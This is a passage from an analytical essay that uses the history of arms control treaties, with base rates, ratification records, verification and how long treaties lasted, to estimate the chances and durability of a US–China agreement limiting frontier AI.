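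Agreements among many countries take about as long, on average. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a dataset of 170 such agreements on several subjects, which records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 negotiations. For agreements since 1945, the mean time from first written proposal to signature is 2.9 years, and for security agreements proposed by a great power it is 3.2 years. Simonelli found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security talks ran longer and talks on other subjects ran shorter.

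Individual cases vary far more than those averages suggest. Diplomats in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before governments signed it in January 1993. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took less than three years of formal negotiation, from January 1994 to September 1996, but governments had been discussing a full test ban since the 1950s.

Negotiations can go faster without the states least willing to agree. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe how a group of states left a deadlocked United Nations forum in 2007 and wrote a ban on cluster munitions under a two-year deadline, with voting in place of vetoes. The convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

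In early December 2026, the Metaculus question about limiting frontier AI before 2029 had about 25 months left. Only START II, SORT and New START went from first talks to signature in less time, and all three could draw on START I. SALT I, the quickest of the Soviet-era agreements, took 30 months. The United States and China have not opened talks on limiting AI, so to meet that deadline they would have to negotiate a treaty faster than any first agreement in the table was negotiated.

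An informal limit could come faster. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests if talks on a ban began, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. They had not signed an agreement, and the pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A similar pause in large training runs might satisfy the Metaculus question, though it would not be a treaty-level agreement.

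### The attempts that failed

All these averages cover negotiations that ended in a signature. The Baruch Plan is in the table as a reminder that others didn't.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. It would also punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

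*Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, studies another failure alongside the 1958–1961 test moratorium. Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" at a conference in Geneva in July 1955. Under the proposal, the superpowers would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Soviet leaders regarded it as licensed spying and refused. Countries on both sides of the old Cold War divide signed an Open Skies Treaty in 1992, 37 years later.

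Some talks failed, even after years of work. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. They then opened new talks with a different mandate and signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe within 20 months. American and Soviet officials discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 without result. In 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on a framework for START III, but their governments never turned it into a treaty.

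Leaving out these failures does not bias the 9%, because it is a share of calendar years, and a year in which talks collapsed counts as a year without a signature, just like a year without talks. The failures do affect estimates of how likely a proposal is to succeed. If the Baruch Plan is the only failure counted, seven of eight attempts succeeded, or 88%. Six more failures would lower that to 50%. This estimate depends almost entirely on how thoroughly someone has searched for failures and on whether they count a speech or a leaked draft as an attempt.

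Nobody appears to have published a good dataset of proposed arms control agreements, failures included. The well-known collections start from agreements that states reached:

- Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, whether between two states or many. The definition is broad. It takes in demilitarised zones and terms that a winner imposed on a loser, such as the Treaty of Versailles.
- The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers arms control and disarmament agreements since 1817. Researchers working with it in 2026 had 128 agreements.
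- SIPRI's *Annexes*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, sort agreements into universal, regional and bilateral treaties.
- *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* uses 22 cases since the end of the First World War and looks for the conditions under which they succeeded.

The closest thing to a list of proposed agreements is a dataset that accompanies *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, by the political scientist Sarah Kreps. Its catalogue entry describes it as covering all arms control agreements "proposed since 1945", with dates of signature and entry into force "if applicable", so it may include proposals that nobody signed. But the entry does not define a proposal or give the number that failed, so it is not enough to calculate a success rate.

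Vaynman also analyses pairs of adversaries that reached no agreement. This helps in estimating a rate of agreement per pair, but "no agreement" can include both governments whose talks failed and governments that never held talks. The Uppsala researchers may eventually make it possible to separate the two, since the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* describes a project to develop data on negotiations as well as agreements.

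### Zero in 47 years for the United States and China

In the 47 years from 1979 to 2025, Washington and Beijing signed no binding bilateral limit on arms, though they did agree to several confidence-building measures and political promises. In 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin said they would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries, but neither side could verify this, and either could re-aim its missiles within minutes. The same year their defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. The two countries added a military hotline in 2008, and in 2014 they signed two non-binding memoranda, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on conduct when ships and aircraft meet.

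Zero is a poor forecast, though, because 47 years without an event do not prove it impossible. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to avoid a forecast of zero. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* years, the rule puts the chance for the next year at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with the event and one without. The rule assumes that every annual rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then updates on the years observed.

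For the United States and China, that gives (0 + 1)/(47 + 2) = 1/49, or about 2% a year. Over three years, it gives 1 − (48/49)³, or about 6%.

The 2% depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the only success in that calculation is the imaginary one. Adding half a success and half a failure instead, another common convention, gives 0.5/48, or about 1% a year and 3% over three years. The choice barely affects the US–Soviet figure, which is 9.8% under Laplace's rule, because that calculation includes seven real successes.

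Laplace's rule also ignores everything except the count. At the end of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had gone 26 years without signing a limit on their nuclear forces, so the rule would have put the chance of an agreement the next year at 1/28, or 3.6%. They signed SALT I five months later. Anyone who knew that formal talks had been running for two years should have given a much higher estimate. Checking for similar talks with China in December 2026 gives a discouraging result.

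### What China has signed

China has joined arms control treaties, but mostly ones that nearly every country has joined. It acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states. It bars China from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons and requires it to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race, but it does not limit how many warheads China can have.

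The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, banning an entire class of weapon and requiring international inspections. China and the United States both signed it in January 1993 and ratified it on April 25, 1997, four days before it took effect. So the two countries can accept the same intrusive inspections, at least under a multilateral treaty and for weapons that neither considered essential.

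The United States and China also both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on its first day, September 24, 1996. Neither has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they do. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) attributes China's ratification problems less to legislative deadlock than to strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

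China has also accepted numerical limits with a former enemy. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that capped troops and major weapons within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and provided for inspections. China and the Soviet Union had fought along that frontier in 1969, but by 1997 the signatories were on good terms, so the agreement is a better precedent for states whose relations have already improved than for active rivals.

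China has long held that the United States and Russia must cut their nuclear forces first. That position reflects its smaller arsenal, which Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the other two. Equal limits would either freeze China at a disadvantage or permit it to build several thousand more. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that China's 2025 white paper on arms control acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks. But the white paper proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt China's own policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which critics call unenforceable.

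American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China later suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026, officials from both countries met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral meetings to discuss a narrower issue, American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

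The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reported that Trump called for three-way arms control negotiations after Xi's September visit. The result in Shenzhen on November 19 was a sentence in the three presidents' peace declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but contained no steps towards limits.

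The Arms Control Association noticed that a statement Xi released before the meeting did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first, which could be a softening. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. If Trump's account is right, China still held to the condition in private, and its absence from one public statement means little.

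The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports no nuclear arms negotiations between the United States and either Russia or China as of December 2026. It adds that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. New START expired in February 2026 with no attempt at a successor.

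More modest measures look easier to agree on. China and Russia already notify each other of certain missile launches, as do the United States and Russia, and China voluntarily gave the United States notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way notification agreement as one of the more feasible next steps. It also raises the more ambitious idea of a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. Such a ceiling would be the first numerical limit shared by the United States and China, but it would not be legally binding or force China to give anything up.

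### How far the choice of cases moves the answer

The same arithmetic gives very different results for other periods, kinds of agreement and pairs of states. In the table, the US–China bilateral figure uses Laplace's rule, and the others are simple shares of years.

| Countries and period | What counts | Count | Annual rate | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and USSR/Russia, 1946–2025 | Limit on nuclear forces or testing, signed | 11 in 80 | 13.8% | 36% |
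| US and USSR/Russia, 1946–2025 | Limit on nuclear forces, signed | 7 in 80 | 8.8% | 24% |
| US and USSR/Russia, 1946–2025 | The same, and it later took effect | 5 in 80 | 6.3% | 18% |
| US and USSR/Russia, 1946–2025 | The same, with on-site inspections | 3 in 80 | 3.8% | 11% |
| US and USSR/Russia, 1972–1993 | Limit on nuclear forces, signed | 5 in 22 | 22.7% | 54% |
| US and USSR/Russia, 1994–2025 | Limit on nuclear forces, signed | 2 in 32 | 6.3% | 18% |
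| US and China, 1979–2025 | Bilateral binding limit on arms | 0 in 47 | 2.0% | 6% |
| US and China, 1979–2025 | Multilateral ban on a weapon or its testing, signed by both | 2 in 47 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Three rival pairs pooled | Bilateral limit on nuclear forces, signed | 7 in 155 | 4.5% | 13% |

The row with 11 signing years includes the test bans of 1963, 1974, 1976 and 1996, all of which are on Baker's list of nuclear treaties. Without the test bans, the count is seven. It falls to five if we also leave out SALT II and START II, which never entered into force and are not on Baker's list of arms limitation treaties. Only the INF Treaty, START I and New START, all signed after 1986, both took effect and included on-site inspections, so forecasters have three precedents in 80 years for a verified AI treaty.

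For the United States and China, the multilateral row counts the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty. It could reasonably also include the 1980 convention that restricts the use of landmines, incendiaries and some other conventional weapons, which would bring the count to three treaties in 47 years, or 6.4% a year. The row is relevant because Metaculus's treaty questions do not require a bilateral deal. But both countries signed the chemical weapons and test ban treaties within a four-year span in the 1990s, and they have jointly signed no comparable ban since 1996.

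Washington and Moscow are the obvious precedent because they signed treaties, so a rate based only on them is biased upward. The pooled row adds two pairs that never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals: the US and China, over 47 years, and India and Pakistan, over the 28 years from 1998 to 2025 when both were openly nuclear-armed. Including them halves the rate to 4.5%. Adding other pairs that never agreed on limits, such as India and China, would lower it further.

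The nuclear record may also overstate how readily states sign arms control agreements. Baker counts over a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas of arms control since the Second World War. Governments have spent far more effort on limiting nuclear weapons than on limiting anything else, and a forecaster who applies the nuclear record to AI assumes they will make a similar effort there.

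Worldwide counts are almost no guide to how often one pair of rivals signs agreements. Vaynman counts 225 arms control agreements in a little over three centuries, or about seven a decade across all countries. That makes arms control only somewhat more common than war between states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats this scarcity as a puzzle, since rivals could in principle save the cost of arming by negotiating.

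The worldwide data are more useful for showing how the pace has changed. Using the Uppsala database, Wan and colleagues found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They use "independent" loosely, since they include New START, under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other, but the drop is too large for that to explain. They also found that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements had no oversight, so a forecaster who counts every arms control agreement includes many that nobody could check.

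For a binding bilateral limit between the United States and China, the 2.0% and 4.5% rows are the most defensible starting points. Using the 22.7% rate from 1972 to 1993 would require a reason to think that a comparable period of dealmaking has begun, and no talks on limits are under way. The Metaculus crowd's 3.6% forecast for an agreement on frontier AI falls between 2.0% and 4.5%, though that question defines an agreement more broadly than a binding treaty. A single agreement would also nearly double the 2.0% US–China rate. If the two countries signed a binding limit on any kind of weapon in 2027, Laplace's rule would raise the rate to 3.9%.

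## After signature, do such agreements take effect and hold?

Most of the agreements Washington and Moscow signed to limit their nuclear forces took effect, but none is in force today. Forecasters can be fairly confident that a signed agreement will take effect, but much less confident that it will last 20 years. Governments are much more likely to keep their promises if each side can check on the other.

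### Getting through the Senate

By 1999 the US Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. This 98.6% approval rate greatly overstates the Senate's willingness to approve treaties, because senators can also simply never vote on a treaty, and a president who expects to lose rarely pushes for a vote.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that each treaty goes first to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations and can stay there. Unlike a bill, a stalled treaty does not lapse at the end of a Congress, so the wait can last decades. In 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

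Much of what the Senate approves is also uncontroversial. *Senate Approves Two More Treaties, Bringing Obama Administration's Treaty Record to Fifteen* (Bellinger, 2016) lists six treaties approved in Obama's second term up to July 2016, four on fisheries and two on extradition. The record on nuclear treaties is a better guide to how the Senate would treat an AI agreement.

| Treaty | Senate vote | From signature to entry into force |
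|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 (1972) | 4 months |
| SALT II | None | Never |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 (1988) | 6 months |
| START I | 93–6 (1992) | 40 months |
| START II | 87–4 (1996) | Never |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 48–51 (1999) | Not in force |
| SORT | 95–0 (2003) | 12 months |
| New START | 71–26 (2010) | 10 months |

The five that took effect did so a median of ten months after signature. START I took much longer because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory, had to join the treaty. At the median pace, the United States and China would have to sign an AI treaty by about March 2029 for both to be parties before 2030.

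President Jimmy Carter sent the SALT II treaty to the Senate in June 1979. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only nine votes to six, so the two-thirds majority it needed in the full Senate was already in doubt. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked senators to put off the debate, and they never voted on the treaty. Yet both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did, and the United States stayed within them until November 1986. A forecast question about whether SALT II would enter into force would have resolved as no, even though the unratified treaty restrained the American arsenal for seven years, longer than some ratified agreements last.

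The Senate did vote on the test ban treaty, and rejected it. The treaty had been in committee for two years when Republican leaders scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, including some opponents who did not want to be seen killing the treaty. The vote went ahead, and the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. The defeat removed much of the pressure on China to ratify, but it did not lead the United States to resume nuclear testing, which had stopped in 1992.

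The Senate approved New START with six votes to spare. Obama had promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear warheads, partly to win over Republicans. The treaty was modest, with a familiar partner and a tested inspection system, but 26 senators still voted against it. Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty with China would need votes from both parties.

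Ratification can stall outside the United States, as it did with START II. The US Senate approved the treaty easily, but the Russian parliament didn't approve it until 2000 and attached conditions tied to the ABM Treaty. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

### What presidents gain and lose by avoiding the Senate

The Senate approved nine treaties during Obama's first term, by Bellinger's count. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) reports that the administration concluded 524 executive agreements in the same four years. That is about 58 for every treaty.

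US executive agreements come in two main forms. A *congressional-executive agreement* needs only a simple majority in each house, and Congress has usually given consent in advance through a broad statute. A *sole executive agreement* relies on the president's own powers, such as command of the armed forces. It needs no vote, but the president must report it to Congress.

A president has less freedom to act alone on arms control. Under a 1961 law, the US government can accept a militarily significant limit on its forces or armaments only through a treaty or an act of Congress. President Richard Nixon used the second option for the SALT I limits on missile launchers, which Congress approved by joint resolution. Lawyers could dispute whether a cap on training commercial AI models limits "armaments". Even if it does not, a president would need authority under domestic law to make private companies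 obey the cap.

Executive agreements are easier to make than treaties, but they don't last as long. Nyarko tracked 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared in the State Department's list of agreements in force between 1982 and 2012, and used survival analysis to estimate the annual rate at which they ended. An executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty. If the risk was constant over those 30 years, it was about 2.3% a year for the executive agreement and 0.5% for the treaty.

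Nyarko's explanation is that a Senate fight uses up a president's time and political capital, so a president willing to go through one shows other governments that the commitment is serious. This fits Russia's behaviour in 2002, when Vladimir Putin wanted a formal treaty and got SORT, although President George W. Bush would have been content with something informal.

Koremenos (2019) objects that an agreement's lifespan does not measure how serious the commitment was. The objection is fair in arms control, where negotiators often choose a short term on purpose. SALT I's missile limits were set to run for five years, so their disappearance from a list in 1977 was not a breakdown. Presidents may also send the Senate the agreements they already expect to last. The fourfold gap in annual rates therefore probably exaggerates how much durability a Senate vote adds.

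Political commitments are even weaker. The United States entered the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015 and left in May 2018, even though international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its nuclear limits.

### Violations, and who noticed them

The worst known breach of a modern arms control treaty was the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no verification system, so nobody had a right to inspect Soviet facilities. While serving as one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

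In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had breached it.

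The Krasnoyarsk radar was much easier to detect because it was the size of several football pitches. The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could put large early-warning radars, and in 1983 American satellites spotted this one under construction deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The United States could therefore catch the violation without inspectors. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

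Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three groups of nuclear agreements: non-proliferation treaties, US–Soviet or US–Russian limits, and test bans. Those systems detected the few serious attempts at cheating that are publicly known. Weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon using undeclared facilities while under inspection.

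These results are encouraging, but they cover only known cheating, and outsiders knew little about the scale of the Soviet biological programme for more than a decade. The nuclear systems also had an unusual amount of help from national intelligence agencies. Baker reports that the IAEA depends on these agencies' tips to find suspicious sites, so its success is partly due to them.

The INF Treaty shows what can happen after a violation comes to light. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, and their inspection rights ended ten years later. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles.

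Five years of meetings failed to settle the dispute, and the Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Its officials also pointed out that China, which was not a party, had built large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. American intelligence had detected the Russian missile, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance.

Before the Second World War, governments had even less ability to inspect, but battleships were easy to count. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their largest warships. The American and British allowances were 525,000 tons each and Japan's was 315,000. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and mostly stayed within the totals.

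Japan and Italy cheated on details, building cruisers heavier than their official figures, which foreign navies could not easily check from a distance. A larger problem was that the Washington treaty did not limit how many cruisers each navy could have, so the five navies could legally put their money into cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, the maximum size it allowed, and did so. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed that gap for the United States, Britain and Japan. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties' tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936.

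### The 2015 US–China understanding on cyber theft

The closest precedent for a US–China promise on AI is a 2015 promise on hacking. On September 25 of that year, during Xi's first state visit to Washington, he and Obama said that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments announced it in parallel statements rather than a treaty, as they did with the AI dialogue 11 years later, and it created no inspectors or penalties.

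The United States had pressured China beforehand. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before the visit officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and the two sides settled most of the text within days. The negotiations took far less time than those for any nuclear treaty, but they followed more than two years of public accusations.

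The American security company FireEye, which investigates breaches for corporate clients, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But by its own figures the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The prosecutions may have caused it, or Xi's campaign to tighten control of the armed forces, where some officers had been hacking for private profit. Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect, which would produce the same drop in FireEye's data.

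The two governments reaffirmed the understanding in October 2017, under Trump. A year later a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what it allowed, and in December 2018 American prosecutors charged two more hackers they linked to China's civilian intelligence service. China denied stealing commercial secrets. By the American account, the understanding held for two or three years at most.

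The mildly hopeful lesson for forecasters is that Beijing is willing to make Washington a specific promise about conduct it had previously denied, and that its behaviour may then change for a while. But the threat of sanctions seems to have mattered more than the text, and relations were deteriorating over trade when the promise broke down. The wording also made a violation hard to prove, because it depended on the purpose of the theft. An investigator who finds stolen turbine designs on a Chinese server still has to show that somebody took them to help a company rather than the navy.

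### How long agreements last

The following table measures lifespans from entry into force, not signature. For Open Skies, which continues among its other members, the table gives the length of American membership.

| Agreement | Began | Ended | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | December 1936 | 13.4 | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I missile limits | October 1972 | October 1977 | 5.0 | Expired |
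| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | 29.7 | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31.2 | United States withdrew |
| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 | November 2020 | 18.9 | United States withdrew |
| SORT | June 2003 | February 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15.0 | Expired |

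These treaties lasted a mean of 17 years and a median of 15. Most outlasted the presidents who signed them, and several outlasted the rivalry or the government on the other side. They lasted far longer than the Iran deal (2.8 years) or the cyber understanding (two or three years).

Three of the eight ended because the United States left. Bush announced the ABM withdrawal in December 2001, with the required six months' notice, because the treaty blocked a national missile defence. His administration did not accuse Russia of a breach. Russian cheating was the main stated reason for leaving the INF Treaty. The Trump administration left Open Skies after complaining that Russia restricted observation flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left a year later.

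Each of these treaties had an exit clause, so leaving did not break its rules. Nyarko cites Koremenos's finding that 70% of agreements in a random sample from the United Nations treaty collection had such a clause. American practice makes these clauses easy to use. Joining a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration gave notice without waiting.

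The table also shows four walkouts, three American and one Japanese, over about 136 treaty-years, a rough exit rate of 2.9% a year. At that rate, an average treaty would have about a 75% chance of going ten years without a walkout. Since the start of 2001 there have been three walkouts in about 70 treaty-years, or 4.3% a year, which would lower that chance to 65%. With so few cases, either rate could be wrong by a factor of two.

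A treaty's legal lifespan can also overstate how long it fully operated. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty was in force for 15 years, but its full inspection system operated for only nine. The text allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

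The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much better. Only North Korea withdrew in its first 50 years, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. No country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. A treaty with nearly 190 members can survive a single departure, which would end a bilateral limit.

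### How often governments keep security promises

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick. The largest body of statistics on whether governments keep security promises concerns military alliances, because researchers can see whether an ally joins the fighting when a war starts.

Between 1816 and 1945, states honoured 74.5% of the alliance promises that wars triggered, according to *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000). Studies in the 1980s had found that allies kept their word only about a quarter of the time, which Leeds, Long and Mitchell attributed to a measurement error. Many alliance treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some promise only neutrality, so a state that stays out of a war may be doing what it agreed to. They therefore checked each treaty's terms against the circumstances of each war and counted only the promises that applied.

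Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same approach to a longer period, up to 2003, and found that allies honoured 50% of their commitments overall and 41% of those in defence pacts. Data in Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) show that the drop comes from the period after 1945. Defence pacts were tested 59 times before 1945 and 43 times afterwards. The percentages imply that allies honoured about 36 of the first 59 (61%) but only six of the later 43 (14%).

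An alliance strong enough to deter an attack never enters the sample, as Storm points out, so the results do not show that governments now break six promises in seven. Only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945 were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period, and NATO was not among those tested. The coding is also strict. A state counted as honouring a defence pact only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. Sending weapons or warships to help an ally face down an enemy counted as breaking the promise.

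In the newest estimate, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that members fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of that decline. Two thirds is probably the best single figure for alliances.

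The rate at which states honor alliances doesn't transfer directly to arms control. An alliance promise may go unused for decades and then require a government to go to war, whereas an arms limit requires restraint every day, and both sides usually knew how burdensome that would be when they signed. The samples are also biased in opposite directions. Wars disproportionately test weak alliances, which lowers the measured rate for alliances, while arms control negotiators tend to avoid promises their governments would struggle to keep, which raises it for arms control.

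### Do states sign only what they would have done anyway?

The best-known critique of compliance statistics concerns that upward bias. In the early 1990s several international law scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observed that states comply with most treaties most of the time, even though treaties rarely impose penalties. They concluded that violations usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that talks, technical help and openness would therefore do more good than sanctions.

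Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra whose rehearsals the school board has cut by 75%. A board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts than before might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to keep violating.

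On this view, a treaty's *depth* is what matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A government that never planned to build more than 1,000 missiles can comply perfectly with a limit of 1,000 even though the treaty has changed nothing.

Depth matters because it raises the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating for one period, then loses *c* in each of *T* periods while the other side punishes it by withdrawing cooperation. If the state values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, punishment deters cheating when

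*g* ≤ *c*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ).

Downs and colleagues set *d* at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then deter cheating if the gain is at most about 1.85 times *c*. Permanent punishment raises this limit to 19 times *c*, the highest possible.

In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A 5% cut holds if cheating is punished for just two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent punishment is not enough. The numbers depend on assumptions about trade, but the pattern is general. The calculation also assumes that the other side notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for many periods, as the Soviet biological programme did, the gain accumulates before punishment begins.

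SORT is a clear example of a shallow treaty. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies could not be confident of verifying Russian compliance without START I's inspections, but expected Russia to comply anyway because it could hardly afford a larger arsenal. The limits officially applied only on the last day of 2012, and New START had replaced the treaty almost two years earlier. Coding SORT as a case of successful compliance therefore provides very little evidence about whether rivals keep difficult promises.

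The broadest evidence on treaty effects also supports the emphasis on enforcement. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies on many subjects and statistically combined the 82 of higher quality. They asked whether treaties achieved their aims, a harder test than whether states obeyed the text. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did, but most others did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help. Global Strategy Lab's *most existing international treaties do not work*, the team's own summary, adds that complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with greater effectiveness.

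That last finding needs care when applied to arms control. It comes from pooling security treaties with human rights and environmental ones, and a government's reports on its own prisons are not much like foreign inspectors counting warheads. Inspection also serves a different purpose in arms control. The main punishment available for a violation is that the other side rearms, and that threat has almost no force without inspections to give the other side the warning it needs.

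The best reply to Downs and colleagues comes from comparing similar countries inside and outside a treaty. Simple comparisons had given conflicting results for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because countries with no interest in the bomb had little reason not to join.

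Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to remove that difficulty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, and matched members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. Among the matched cases, the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a weapons effort, compared with 11% of members.

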